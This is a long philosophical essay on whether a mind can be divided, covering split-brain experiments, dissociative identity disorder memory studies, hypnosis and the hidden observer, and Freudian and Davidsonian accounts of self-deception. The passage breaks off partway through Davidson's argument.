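Volz and colleagues think the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. Patients who can't name a picture shown on the left can still match it to a written or spoken word, connect it with related things, and remember it for a later test. Some experiments even suggest that having two streams is an advantage. Callosotomy patients could remember two different sequences of patterns, one on each side, but people with intact brains could not. The patients also found a target in a cluttered display about twice as fast when the display was spread over both sides, which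 didn't help other people. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (Wafa, 2026) reports that they can also draw a circle with one hand and a rectangle with the other at the same time, which most people find very difficult.

These results show that two processes can run side by side, but many processes do so in everyone. De Haan and colleagues give the example of following several moving objects at once. In an ordinary brain, each hemisphere seems to track the objects in one half of the visual field without help from the other, but the person sees them all at once. Whether the mind is divided depends on whether both processes are conscious and, if so, whether they belong to the same consciousness.

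Lövgren argues that at least some patients' experiences are not unified. In the key-and-ring trial, both words guided intelligent behaviour, so the patient presumably experienced both. But she could not use them together. She never said "keyring", and her hand passed over the keyring on the table. Lövgren thinks the best explanation is that she didn't experience the words together.

A natural objection is that the patient in Sperry's trial didn't experience "key" at all. People with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, can often guess correctly what is there. Lövgren answers that they can do little with this information. For example, a thirsty patient with blindsight could say where an object was but did not reach for it, even though it was a glass of water. Sperry's patient, by contrast, understood a word, worked out how a key would feel, and searched for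 one among other objects.

Bayne and Chalmers would reply that experiences can be unified even when access to them isn't, as in Sperling's experiment with the letters. But Sperling's viewers could report any one of the three rows aloud, just not all of them, whereas the callosotomy patient could not report "key" aloud however long the experimenter waited. She may have had a single experience of both words, with each part of it able to influence only some of her responses. Little in her behavior supports this except her ordinary conviction that she is one person, and she expresses that conviction in speech, which depends on the left hemisphere.

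Lövgren's conclusion also holds only if the patient is a single subject. If each hemisphere has its own subject, each subject may have a perfectly unified consciousness.

### Could a single stream change sides?

Tim Bayne later offered a different defence of the view that the patient has a single consciousness, most fully in *The Unity of Consciousness* (2010). He suggested that she may have only one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres as her attention moves. On this account, the stream is in the left hemisphere when she says "ring" and in the right hemisphere when her left hand searches for the key. She has only one of these experiences at a time, so she never has two that fail to join.

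This fits her behaviour in the trial well, since she alternated between talking and searching. It also fits an experiment by Jerre Levy, Colwyn Trevarthen and Sperry, who showed patients composite faces made from the left half of one face and the right half of another. Patients usually relied on the right half when they had to name the face, and on the left half when they had to find a match among pictures, whichever hand they pointed with. The hemisphere suited to the task seemed to take over, and patients did not normally give two competing answers.

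Brain recordings offer some support too. A signal called the P300, which may accompany conscious perception of a target, was weaker when targets appeared on both sides at once than when one appeared alone. This is roughly what we would expect if the two sides were competing for a single resource.

The patients' ability to do two tasks at once is harder for Bayne to explain. If someone is remembering two sequences of patterns, or drawing two different shapes, at the same time, it is natural to think that both hemispheres are conscious at once. Bayne can say that only one of the tasks is conscious at any moment, as when a driver changes gear while thinking about dinner. But if the right hemisphere can do such sophisticated work unconsciously, we have less reason to think that it is conscious when it finds the key.

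### Experiences that only partly overlap

The choice between one stream of consciousness and two assumes that streams cannot share experiences. Michael Lockwood, a British philosopher, took seriously the idea that they might. Suppose that a patient sees "key" through her right hemisphere and "ring" through her left, and that structures deep in the brain, which serve both hemispheres, make her uneasy. She might experience the unease together with "key", and the same unease together with "ring", without experiencing "key" and "ring" together. She would then have more than one stream of consciousness, but not two completely separate ones.

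It is very hard to imagine what this would be like. But Bennett's story about Smith suggests that the difficulty may only mean that nobody can imagine being on both sides of a division at once.

It is also hard in practice to tell partial unity from two streams that happen to contain similar feelings. The patient would say and do the same things whether she had one feeling of unease that belonged to both streams or two separate feelings that were exactly alike. A single brain process behind the unease would be evidence for a shared feeling, but one process could also cause two feelings, just as one bell can wake two people.

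### Joining the halves through the world

The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Consciousness in Action* (1998), questioned the assumption that whatever unifies a mind must be inside the skull. A split-brain patient's two hemispheres share a body that moves through one environment. When she turns her head to the left, information about what was on her left soon reaches both hemispheres. Hurley thought that if feedback through the body is rapid and reliable enough, it might help to unify her consciousness as the corpus callosum once did. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who writes about octopuses and other animals with less centralised nervous systems, took up this idea in *Metazoa* (2020).

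On Hurley's view, cueing may be compatible with a unified mind. Volz and colleagues treat a facial twitch as a signal between two separate systems, but a nerve also carries signals between systems, and we don't usually conclude that it connects two minds. Hurley's idea would also explain why patients seem ordinary at home, where they can move their eyes and hands freely, but strange in experiments that prevent this.

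Cueing may well help to make a split-brain patient one agent again, but it would take further argument to show that it gives her one consciousness. Two people on a tandem coordinate through the frame and pedals without feeling each other's tired legs, and faster signals presumably wouldn't change that. LB's silent counting is more like a message than a shared experience, since he didn't know the number at first and had to find it out.

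Christof Koch, an American neuroscientist, goes to the opposite extreme and looks only at causal connections within the brain. In an abstract for the 2026 symposium, he applied integrated information theory, which identifies a conscious mind with whatever system has the highest degree of internal cause and effect, written Φ. Koch predicts that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres will at some point make Φ lower for the whole cortex than for one of the halves, and one mind will then become two. He thinks that BT's surgeons stopped short of this point and that the complete cases passed it.

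BT's results suggest some kind of threshold, but a sudden loss of information exchange would have produced the same test scores whether or not the number of minds changed. BT also had years to recover, so his scores are weak evidence of what would happen at the moment of cutting. In Oxford University Press' account of the 2017 study, DDC and DDV are a serious challenge to the same theory, because they seemed to remain single agents with no corpus callosum.

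### Is there a whole number of minds?

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote one of the first philosophical papers about these patients, *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971). He went through the possible answers and found a reason to reject each.

There is a problem with each of five accounts of how many minds the patient has. The right hemisphere acts too intelligently and purposefully to be an automaton, with the patient's only mind in the left hemisphere. If it could do the same things without a left hemisphere, we would not hesitate to call it conscious. It seems just as arbitrary to say that the right hemisphere has conscious states that don't add up to a mind. It is also very hard to believe that the patient has two minds, because outside the laboratory the patient is so well integrated. If the patient instead has one mind with an odd mixture of contents, we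 can't understand how a single subject could see both words and be unable to put them together. The last account is that the patient has one mind in daily life and two during the experiments, but all that happens at the start of an experiment is that a word appears on a screen, and nothing else happens to the brain that could create a second mind.

Nagel concluded that there is no whole number of minds that these patients have. This is better read as a doubt about whether their minds can be counted at all, though De Haan and colleagues take it to allow for one and a half first-person perspectives. Our idea of a single mind developed around people whose brains are well connected. It depends on certain abilities going together, such as seeing two words and being able to compare them. When someone has one ability without the other, there may be no answer to how many minds they have, just as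 there may be no answer to how many clouds are in the sky. Nagel thought that these patients put in doubt our idea of a person as "a single subject of experience and action".

His case against two minds relies on how normal the patients seem. Elizabeth Schechter, an American philosopher, thinks their apparent normality is a reason to say that there is one *person*, not one mind. In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), she argues that a patient has two thinkers, one for each hemisphere. Each is a subject of experience and an agent with its own intentions, because it integrates its own perceptions, beliefs and aims in a way that it doesn't integrate them with the other's. However, neither recognizes the other as a separate thinker. When either thinks about itself, it takes itself to be the whole human being, with both hands and one name and history, so there is only one self that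 both are trying to be.

Schechter's view explains Nagel's puzzle quite well. A patient with two thinkers can behave like one person at home if both thinkers are living the same life. This also explains why patients don't complain of an intruder. Critics may feel that Schechter has settled the matter by choosing what to call a person, and Nagel could still ask whether the two thinkers are separate enough to count as two, given everything they share. Her view also depends on the right hemisphere being able to think about itself. Both hemispheres can recognise the patient's own face in a photograph, which is some evidence of this ability, although recognising a face takes less than having an idea of oneself as a person.

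De Haan and colleagues, including Schechter, Bayne, Pinto and Volz, judged in 2020 that the evidence was insufficient to say whether consciousness is split. They suggested a better test, in which the patient would choose freely among four options and signal the choice only by imagining something, while a scanner read the imagery in each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres kept making unrelated choices, it would be hard to maintain that one mind was choosing.

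### Does the soul stay whole?

The operation itself would not have troubled Descartes, because surgeons cut the brain, which he considered part of the body. He thought that the soul acts on the body through the pineal gland, which a callosotomy leaves intact. A dualist can therefore reply that the soul is still whole and only its instrument is damaged, just as a broken cable can stop a switchboard operator from connecting two callers without there being two operators.

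The comparison is awkward for the dualist. If one operator can hear both callers, a broken cable between them hardly matters, because she can repeat to one what the other has said. Similarly, if a single soul receives "key" through the right hemisphere and can speak through the left, it should be able to say "key". Both routes are working, since the patient's left hand finds the key and she says "ring". If she had a soul in touch with both hemispheres, damage to the connection between them would be a poor explanation for her failure to say "key".

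The dualist might say that the soul needs the brain to find words, so it knows about the key but can't name it, as we sometimes can't name someone we recognise. De Haan and colleagues allow for something similar when they suggest that patients who said they had seen "nothing" on the left may only have meant that they couldn't identify it. This would fit DDC, and Pinto's picture of one agent with split perception is probably the one a Cartesian would most like to be true. But the word-finding explanation fits TJ less well, because she said she felt nothing in her left hand, rather than that she felt something she couldn't name.

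Even the patient DDC could not tell whether two shapes were the same. Comparing two things one is aware of seems to be a task for the soul itself, and defenders of the Achilles argument thought only a simple subject could do it. If a patient can't compare two shapes, these defenders can hardly insist that a simple subject must be aware of both.

Descartes could more easily accept Bayne's switching stream, because a soul that attended to each hemisphere in turn would have no parts. He explained inner conflict in much the same way, as one soul rapidly changing direction. But the soul would have to forget "ring" completely whenever it turned to "key", since otherwise it could compare them. A dualist can attribute this forgetting to the brain, since Descartes thought that much of memory depends on traces there.

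Another possibility is that the soul deals only with the left hemisphere and that the right is a machine. John Eccles, an Australian neurophysiologist and a dualist, defended a similar view, that the self-conscious mind has direct contact only with the speaking half of the brain. Descartes could have explained the right hemisphere this way, since he thought that the body could do a great deal by itself. But in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he argued that no machine could use words flexibly enough to answer whatever anyone says to it, and he took this ability to distinguish beings with minds. The right hemisphere usually can't speak, so it fails this test, but it can understand words and follow fairly complicated instructions. In a few patients it has reportedly begun to produce speech years after surgery. If it ever held a conversation of its own, Descartes would have to accept that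 it had a soul or give up the test.

*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* defends the unity of the self by citing patients' reports. Some patients temporarily have an "alien hand", which might reach for one piece of clothing when they want another. They find this annoying, but they describe a disobedient limb, not a second personality. These reports are good evidence about the self that is speaking but poor evidence that there is no other, since a second self in the right hemisphere would usually be unable to speak, and the first might not know about it.

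Descartes would find partial unity the hardest interpretation to accept. He regarded a feeling as a mode of one mind, so if a patient's unease occurs together with "key" and also together with "ring", all three must belong to the same mind. He also told Arnauld that there can be nothing in the mind, considered as a thinking thing, of which the mind is not aware. He could hardly allow one mind to be aware of both words but never of both together. He would not welcome Nagel's conclusion either, because if substances can each exist without the others, there should be a whole number of them.

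Surgery bears on the claim that the thinker is simple only if the brain, or the human being, does the thinking. In that case the thinker has parts by Descartes' own standard. Wafa points out that people who have lost an entire hemisphere still have a unified conscious life, so half of the thinking thing can keep thinking without the rest. But materialists believed that the thinker had parts before anyone operated, and dualists will say that the soul is now using half a brain. Sperry thought that conscious experience influences what the brain does, but he rejected dualism in the subtitle of his 1980 paper, *Mind-Brain Interaction: Mentalism, Yes; Dualism, No*.

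A dualist who is convinced by the evidence for two streams can still hold that souls are indivisible, by accepting that the patient has two of them. Descartes wrote in the *Passions* that each of us has only one soul, so he would have to make an exception, but each of the two souls could still have no parts. This raises the question of where the second soul came from. God might add it when the surgeon finishes cutting the corpus callosum. Or there may have been two all along, sharing so much information through the corpus callosum that they never disagreed. In that case the rest of us may have two souls as well, and introspection wouldn't reveal it, because each soul would find only itself.

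## Do dissociative disorders and hypnosis reveal several selves in one person?

Some people who have never had brain surgery also seem to have more than one mind. In *Apparent Amnesia*, Huntjens (2003) retells the case of Rebecca, who came to her psychotherapy session, whispered "hide!" and got down on the floor behind her chair. She left when the therapist indicated that the session was over. Later that day she phoned to apologise for missing it. When the therapist told her she had been there, she thought the therapist must be lying and couldn't see why.

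Psychiatrists call this condition dissociative identity disorder (multiple personality disorder until 1994). The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, requires two or more distinct personality states, with a marked break in the person's sense of self and of control over her actions. A clinician may observe these changes or the patient may report them, as *The Overlap of Dissociative Identity Disorder and Narcissistic Features in an Adolescent* explains. The patient must also have repeated memory gaps too large to be ordinary forgetting. According to *Unraveling the Layers*, the symptoms must also cause distress or impairment, and must not result from a religious or cultural practice, a drug or another illness. About 1.5% of American adults meet the criteria in a given year, according to *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025).

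The idea of dissociation comes from the French psychologist Pierre Janet, who in 1889 described a "disaggregation" of experiences that normally belong together. One of his patients, Lucie, could chat with a visitor while her hand wrote answers to questions that Janet whispered behind her. One answer was that someone other than Lucie was hearing him. Janet proposed giving this someone a name. The written reply was a refusal, but when he insisted, the hand wrote "Adrienne". After that, he reported, the new character became more definite. It is hard to tell whether Janet discovered Adrienne or helped to create her, and psychiatrists still disagree about later cases for the same reason.

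### Trauma or suggestion?

According to the trauma model, the disorder begins as a defence. A child who depends on the person abusing her can't escape, so she separates the abuse from the rest of her life. In one version, some identities keep the memories and the fear, while others know nothing about them and continue with school and later work.

Patients' histories fit this model. Huntjens cites surveys in which 89% to 97% of patients reported childhood abuse. *Dissociation, trauma, and borderline personality disorder* describes a meta-analysis that found strong associations between dissociation and abuse by caregivers. A study that followed people for two decades also found that earlier, longer and more severe trauma predicted more dissociation. But these last two findings concern dissociation in general, which includes feeling detached from one's body, and few people who dissociate have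 separate identities. Bachrach and Huntjens point out that nobody has yet followed the course of the disorder itself from childhood, so the evidence about how it starts consists largely of what adult patients remember.

According to the sociocognitive model, patients learn to see themselves as several people. Someone with violent mood swings and a confused sense of identity looks for an explanation. She finds one in films and books, and a therapist may encourage it by asking to speak to "the part" that is angry. Supporters of this model don't say that patients are lying or that their suffering is unreal.

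This model explains the history of the diagnosis better. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and the philosopher Daniel Dennett spent months meeting patients and therapists. *Speaking for our selves* (Humphrey and Dennett, 1989) reports that therapists had described about 200 cases up to 1980 and some 4,000 by the time of writing. Early patients usually had two or three personalities, but in a later survey the median was eleven. It is hard to see why childhood abuse would have changed so much in so short a time. Doctors may have missed many earlier cases, but this wouldn't explain why patients now had more personalities.

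Humphrey and Dennett also found surprisingly little evidence from outside the clinic. Many patients had jobs and families, yet the investigators repeatedly found that nobody seemed to have noticed anything very peculiar before the diagnosis. However, they also watched a recording of a young woman, Bonny, who turned into a character called Death in her first and only session of hypnosis and shouted threats at the hypnotist. They doubted that an eager therapist could have invented the character so quickly. But people under hypnosis are unusually open to suggestion, so even this case is not clear evidence that Death existed beforehand.

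Some researchers approach the dispute by comparing patients with healthy people who pretend to have the disorder. *Dissociative identity state-dependent working memory in dissociative identity disorder* reports that the most often repeated difference is that patients have poorer memories and react more slowly. This is some evidence against deliberate faking, although depression or medication could also slow patients down. It is little evidence against the sociocognitive model, according to which patients sincerely come to believe in their identities.

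The two sides have moved closer. Bachrach and Huntjens explain that both now accept a mixture of causes, including inherited tendencies, family problems and lack of support. Proponents of newer versions of the sociocognitive model accept that many patients suffered trauma, but don't treat it as the direct cause. But the dispute isn't over. *Electroconvulsive therapy in an adolescent with dissociative identity disorder and depression*, published in April 2026, states that the evidence "consistently supports the trauma model".

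Neither model settles how many minds a patient has. Abuse might lead a child to imagine that she is several people, and a therapist's suggestions might conceivably divide a previously undivided person. Testing what each identity knows is a more useful way to find out whether the identities are separate.

### What one identity knows about another

Earlier experimenters taught something to one of a patient's identities and asked another to recall it. The second identity usually said she couldn't, and some experimenters took this as proof of amnesia. Huntjens objected that the answer only repeats what patients already say about themselves. She wanted a test that would detect a memory whether or not the patient knew she had it.

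She recruited 31 patients in the Netherlands and Belgium who could switch identities on request. One identity saw a list of 24 vegetables, animals and flowers three times. The patient then switched, and the experimenter asked the second identity what she knew about the list. The main results came from the 21 patients who said they knew nothing. The second identity then learned a new list, with different vegetables and animals, and furniture in place of flowers.

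Learning one set of vegetables makes it harder to recall another, because the old words interfere with the new ones. Furniture, which was not on the first list, should be unaffected. If the second identity had no access to the first list, she should have recalled the new vegetables and animals as easily as the furniture. Instead, the patients' average score for vegetables and animals fell from 3.9 on the first list to 2.9 on the second, while their score for the category that changed stayed about the same (3.8 and 4.0). Twenty-five women without the disorder showed the same kind of interference. The second identities also gave words from the first list by mistake about as often as these women did.

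A week later, the second identity recognised half of the words from the list she said she had never seen, and 65% of the words from her own. She wrongly recognised only 14% of words that were on neither list, so she wasn't simply saying yes. She was no better than the women without the disorder at telling which list a word came from, although this should be easy for someone who has seen only one list.

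Huntjens also tested 25 simulators, who had watched a documentary about a patient, invented an identity and practised switching for a week. They couldn't prevent the interference either. The test is therefore good at revealing memories, but it can't identify pretenders, so it doesn't show whether the patients believed what they said.

A later experiment partly answered that. In *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder*, Huntjens, Peters and colleagues (2006) gave 22 patients a multiple-choice test. Someone who knows nothing about the material should score at about chance. The patients scored below chance, which is hard to do without some idea of the right answers. Simulators also scored below chance, but they chose different kinds of wrong answer. The researchers concluded that the patients were not following a carefully planned strategy of deception, and suggested that they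 held false beliefs about their own memories.

Defenders of the trauma model could reply that patients have no reason to block out the names of vegetables. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, therefore used facts from the patients' own lives. An identity who remembered a traumatic past answered questions about herself, such as her best friend, favourite food and hobby. Another identity, who said she had no memory of that past, answered the same questions about herself and then tried to give the first identity's answers.

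Two weeks later, the second identity memorised three new words. She then saw words on a computer and had to press "yes" for any of those three and "no" for anything else. Some of the other words were details from her own answers, some came from the first identity's answers, and the rest were irrelevant. People usually hesitate slightly before rejecting a word that means something to them.

The nine patients whose results the researchers used took 461 milliseconds on average to reject irrelevant words, 491 to reject their own details and 487 to reject the other identity's. So the other identity's details slowed them down almost as much as their own. A comparison group of 27 people without the disorder had no other identity, so the words standing in for its details were irrelevant to them, and they rejected these as quickly as the other irrelevant words. Another 23 people, all amateur actors,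 tried to hide what their invented identity wasn't supposed to know, but their reaction times showed that they recognized it.

The experiment tested only nine patients, and their hesitation over their own details, which was meant to show that the test worked, was not quite statistically significant. The other identity's details might also have seemed familiar without bringing back any conscious memory. The researchers answered that the patients would then have rated those details as more personally relevant than irrelevant words. The patients did rate them somewhat higher, at 3.7 against 2.6 out of 9, but with so few patients this difference could easily be chance. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the patients had the information, but weaker evidence that they could have consciously recalled it.

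### How complete is the leak?

Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021) tested memory for events more directly in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*. One identity heard a story about either looking for clothes online or feeding ducks in a park, and repeated each sentence as if it were happening to her. A second identity heard the other story. In another experiment, each identity did odd tasks, such as colouring in shapes or folding a paper pointer to point at photographs of celebrities. The researchers then had the patients switch back to the first identity and asked which events she recognised. They compared the patients with actors simulating the disorder, people who had received only the first story and tasks, and people who had received everything. The figures are the average percentages of true details each group recognised.

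| Group | First story | Second story | First tasks | Second tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 67 | 35 | 79 | 38 |
| Simulators | 83 | 1 | 92 | 3 |
| People given only the first set | 86 | 2 | 89 | 10 |
| People given both sets | 84 | 88 | 93 | 95 |

The patients recognised far more of the second identity's experiences than they could have by guessing, but far fewer than people who had gone through both sets without switching. These results therefore look more like partial amnesia than the earlier ones do. But this test is easy to fake, since anyone can press the key for "no", as the simulators did. A patient who is convinced she can't know something may press it too.

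Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, changed one number, the standard deviation of the patients' scores for the second story, which doubled to 36 percentage points. The average is still 35%. With so wide a spread, some patients probably recognised most of the story and others almost none of it. So the barrier between identities may be real for a few patients, and the average would not show this.

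Marsh and colleagues favour an explanation based on beliefs about memory. Remembering often takes effort, and people don't make the effort if they are sure there is nothing to remember. A patient who believes that another identity was in control yesterday may not try to remember yesterday, or may take a memory that does come to her as someone else's. This would explain why indirect tests reveal more than direct questions, and how patients can be sincere but wrong.

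Bachrach and Huntjens say that twenty years of such research have disproved the supposed division into sealed compartments. Huntjens took part in much of that research, but another team has replicated the word-list result. The conclusion seems right for patients in general, although all these experiments needed patients stable enough to switch on request, and others might perform differently.

### Why shared memory matters

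Memory loss was the best evidence that the identities in dissociative identity disorder are separate minds. In the split-brain patient TJ, information about a touch on one hand mostly failed to reach whatever controlled the other hand. In dissociative identity disorder, information usually reaches the other identity, but the patient doesn't recognise it as hers. If an agent acts on its own view of the world, two identities that share the same knowledge are much weaker candidates for separate agents than two strangers are.

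Shared memory doesn't strictly prove that there is only one mind, since two minds could draw on the memories stored in one brain. Kant also imagined a series of substances, each passing its memories to the next. Complete amnesia would not have proved that there were two minds, because a man who sang at a party last night is still the same man if he remembers nothing of it. The experiments remove a reason for believing in several minds, and without it the simpler view is that there is one.

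A patient may still have several conceptions of herself. She may think of herself as a frightened child at one time and a capable mother at another, with a different name, age and history for each. In the 2012 experiment, patients rated their own identity's details at 7.6 for personal relevance, about twice as high as the other identity's, even though both sets of details slowed them down. But these differences may be shallower than they seem. Bachrach and Huntjens report that patients say they lack a clear sense of who they are, but that indirect tests show nothing unusual in how their ideas about themselves are organised.

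### The hidden observer

In dissociative disorders, identities mostly take turns, so they don't show that a person can have two minds at the same moment. In the 1970s the American psychologist Ernest Hilgard thought hypnosis might show this. He hypnotised people, suggested that they would feel no pain, and had them put an arm in ice water. Those who responded well to hypnosis often said it hardly hurt. Hilgard then told them some hidden part of them might know more, and that it could answer by pressing a key or by speaking when he gave a signal. Some of them now reported considerable pain. He called the source of this second report the "hidden observer".

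According to *Hypnosis and the unity of consciousness*, Hilgard thought hypnosis showed that the unity of consciousness is an illusion. But it is unclear what he thought the hidden observer was. In a 1973 essay, according to *Hilgard's Hidden Observer*, he seems to treat it as a second centre of consciousness beside the main one. He later called it a metaphor for information that a hypnotised person takes in without being conscious of it. On that description, the person has only one consciousness, which doesn't include the pain.

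In 1980 the psychologist Nicholas Spanos and his colleague Erin Hewitt repeated the experiment with different instructions. They told some people, much as Hilgard had, that their hidden part would be more aware of what was happening to the arm than their hypnotised part. They told others that it would be less aware. The first group's hidden observers reported more pain than the people had reported openly, and the second group's reported less. Spanos concluded that experimenters were creating the hidden observer.

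In *The hidden observer*, Kihlstrom and Barnier (2005) defend Hilgard against a later experiment of the same kind. When told that the hidden part would be less aware, hypnotised people responded very differently from people pretending to be hypnotised, so pretence can't be the whole explanation. More importantly, hypnosis works through the wording of suggestions. If the right words can stop an arm from hurting, we should expect other words to change what a hidden part feels, and this doesn't show that the feeling is unreal.

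This is a good reply to the charge of fakery. It gives weaker support to Hilgard's claim about the unity of consciousness, because that claim requires an observer who was in pain before anyone asked. If the instructions determine whether the observer feels more or less than the hypnotised person, its reports are poor evidence of what happened earlier.

A single consciousness could also explain the reports. Someone absorbed in a film may not notice her stiff neck until a friend asks about it. A hypnotised person may likewise turn her attention away from her arm, and turn it back when the hypnotist asks for the part of her that knows about the pain. This is harder to believe if her hand signals pain while she says she feels none. Still, people can give two messages at once without having two minds, as when a guest praises the soup while pushing it away.

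### Several selves or one subject?

Humphrey and Dennett accept that a body can have several selves because they require little of a self. They deny that anyone has an inner supervisor who does their thinking. Most people instead have a "Head of Mind", which, like a head of state, represents the whole to itself and to others without running everything. Usually one candidate wins this position early in life, but when several are about equally strong, they may keep replacing one another. One of their examples is Mary, a depressed and forgetful woman who at other times is the flirtatious Sally or the furious Hatey.

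On this view it doesn't matter much where the selves came from. Humphrey and Dennett met a former patient, Frances, whose father had given her a new name each time he abused her. They argue that she would have been no less multiple if a therapist had suggested the names thirty years later. They conclude that the reasons for saying such a person has several selves can be as good as the reasons for saying anyone else has one.

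But Humphrey and Dennett set out what real multiplicity would require. Each self would have to claim control of the body while it was present, convince itself and other people of its importance, and have no better access to the other selves' memories than one person has to another's. They admitted that no known case met all these conditions, though they believed that memory tests had found genuine amnesia between personalities. The later experiments count against this, so most of the patients tested would fail their standard. They could lower it to require only separate, sincerely held self-conceptions.

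Tim Bayne describes the same patients as single subjects whose representations of themselves change. Since he takes the subject of experience to be an animal, Mary remains one subject whichever name she answers to. She lacks something like what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls narrative unity, which holds between experiences that fit together around the goals a person attributes to herself. Her experiences at any one moment may be as unified as anyone else's.

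Much of this disagreement is about the word "self". Both sides deny that Mary's body houses several souls, and both accept that she has several pictures of who she is. Humphrey and Dennett use "self" for what these pictures portray, while Bayne thinks there is also someone who has the pictures. The difference could matter to Mary if, for example, a dentist is going to hurt her tomorrow while she is calling herself Sally. On Bayne's view, she has reason to dread the pain because she will feel it. If Sally is a separate subject, Mary might only feel sorry for her.

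Bayne reaches his answer partly because he counts subjects by counting animals, and no discovery about Mary's experiences could overturn that choice. The evidence matters more if we ask whether anything in her is divided in the way two people's minds are.

### Two subjects or one in two roles?

A convincing change of character doesn't show that there are two subjects, because actors can produce the same effect. In the experiments by Marsh and colleagues, a researcher who didn't know which participants were actors rated actors and patients about equally for amnesia and for changes of voice and posture, although she more often suspected the actors of feigning. Unlike an actor playing Hamlet, who knows that he isn't Hamlet, a patient may really believe that she isn't Mary. But her sincerity isn't enough either, because people can be mistaken about who they are.

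Better evidence would be indirect tests confirming that information fails to pass between identities, as they largely do for the two halves of a split brain. Better still would be two experiences at the same time, such as one identity's headache and another's enjoyment of a song, that nobody felt together. Identities that take turns can't show this, since nobody feels Monday's and Tuesday's experiences together. Some of Huntjens' patients did say that two identities had been present at once, but they said it to explain how the second identity knew about the first one's word list, which sounds more like one consciousness than two.

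The case for several agents is a little stronger. Humphrey and Dennett met a young man who said he had tried for months to grow a beard, but someone kept shaving it off and he didn't know who. If this is true, he had two conflicting aims and acted on each for part of the day. To count as a sub-agent, the part of him that shaved would also need its own beliefs, and shared memory makes that doubtful. He may have been more like a drinker who hides bottles from himself, except that he didn't realise he was the one doing it.

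Descartes could accept nearly all of this. He held that a mind would remain the same mind even if all its thoughts and wishes changed, so Mary and Sally could be successive states of one simple soul. He would have more trouble with a patient who sincerely denied what she knew, because he thought we are aware of whatever is in our minds. But he could reply that the memory stays in the brain until the soul looks for it, which is close to how Marsh and colleagues explain the amnesia.

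Some therapists now avoid treating identities as people. In the approach Bachrach and Huntjens describe, patient and therapist relabel each identity as a "mode", one of the emotional states that everybody moves between. In a small study, six of eight patients no longer met the criteria for the disorder after treatment. We would expect this if each patient was one person who had been wrong about herself. Someone who believes the identities were separate subjects would have to say that they merged or that the treatment ended some of them.

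## Must irrational thought be explained by dividing the person?

Patients with dissociative identity disorder may sincerely deny knowing things that indirect tests show they know. People with no disorder seem to do something similar when they deceive themselves. Martin, for example, has been coughing for three months and losing weight. His father had the same symptoms before he died of lung cancer. Martin tells his wife that the dust at work is to blame, leaves a letter from the hospital unopened, and changes the channel when a programme about cancer comes on. He says he is fine and seems to mean it, but he has quietly made a will.

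When one person lies to another, the liar knows the truth and the victim doesn't. If Martin plays both roles, he must believe that he is ill and also believe that he isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls this the static paradox. There is also a dynamic paradox about how he could carry out the deception. Martin would know exactly what he was planning, and a trick rarely works on someone who knows the plan.

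Both paradoxes would disappear if one part of Martin deceived another.

### Freud's divisions

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, divided the mind in two ways. In the version he published in 1900, a censor stands between the unconscious and the thoughts a person can bring to mind. Freud later compared the unconscious to a crowded entrance hall, with a watchman who decides which impulses may enter the drawing room where consciousness sits. Impulses he turns away may still slip past in disguise, as dreams or slips of the tongue. Freud was mostly interested in forbidden wishes, but the model is easy to apply to Martin, whose watchman keeps the thought that he has cancer in the entrance hall.

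In 1923 Freud divided the mind into the id, the ego and the superego. The id contains the drives, the superego contains the standards a child adopts from its parents, and the ego has to deal with both of them and with the outside world. Freud had noticed that patients resisted treatment without realising it. He thought the ego was responsible, so part of the ego had to be unconscious too. On this version, Martin's ego unconsciously keeps the thought of cancer away to spare itself anxiety.

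Descartes denied that there could be unconscious thoughts. Even if there are some, they wouldn't show that the mind has separable parts, because a thing without parts might be aware of some of its states and not others.

### Sartre's objection to the censor

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre objected in 1943 that the censor only moves the puzzle elsewhere. Freud had reported that patients start to resist when the analyst gets close to the truth. They refuse to talk, make up dreams or stop coming. Sartre argued that only the censor could be responsible for this resistance, because the repressed wish pushes towards consciousness, and the conscious patient is no better than the analyst at recognising the hidden truth and often came for treatment to find it.

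A censor has to be selective. It lets Martin feel hungry and remember his dentist's appointment but stops the thought of cancer, and when the post arrives it has to tell the hospital's letter from the electricity bill. Sartre thought it could do this only if it knew what it was hiding, and he held that nobody can know something without being aware of knowing it. The censor would therefore have to be aware of the illness in order not to be aware of it, which is what was puzzling about Martin. Giving the censor its own censor would only start a regress.

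A Freudian can reject the claim that all knowledge is conscious, since Freud's theory denies it. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages without being aware of anything. This reply works well for simple sorting, but Martin's behaviour is more complex. He remembers an urgent errand whenever the clinic is likely to ring, and he has started avoiding a neighbour who is a nurse. A filter that could arrange all this would need to understand a good deal about hospitals and neighbours, so it would begin to look like a sub-agent, even if an unconscious one.

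A Freudian could also say that the censor deceives Martin but not itself. Sartre's contradiction arises only if the censor's awareness is also Martin's. If it isn't, the censor is an ordinary liar and Martin is its victim. But then it is hard to see why his wife should be angry with him when she finds the letter.

In Freud's later version, the ego hides threats from itself, without a separate censor. But someone who accepts this version still has to explain how one ego can recognise a threat and remain ignorant of it.

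Sartre himself thought that people hide things from themselves consciously, by distracting themselves. He cited married patients of the psychiatrist Wilhelm Stekel who dreaded sexual pleasure and did their household accounts in their heads to avoid noticing it. They could do this without a censor, but they had to have some idea of what they were trying not to notice.

### Causes that aren't reasons

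Donald Davidson defended a much thinner version of Freud's division in several essays, which appear together in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). The main argument comes from "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) and goes roughly like this:

1. When a thought or action is rational, the mental states that cause it are also reasons for it.
2. In the irrational cases that puzzle us, a mental state causes a thought or action without being a reason for it.
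3. This happens quite normally between two people, when a state of one person's mind affects the other's.
4. So to explain irrationality in one person, we have to suppose that the person's mind has parts that affect each other in a similar way.

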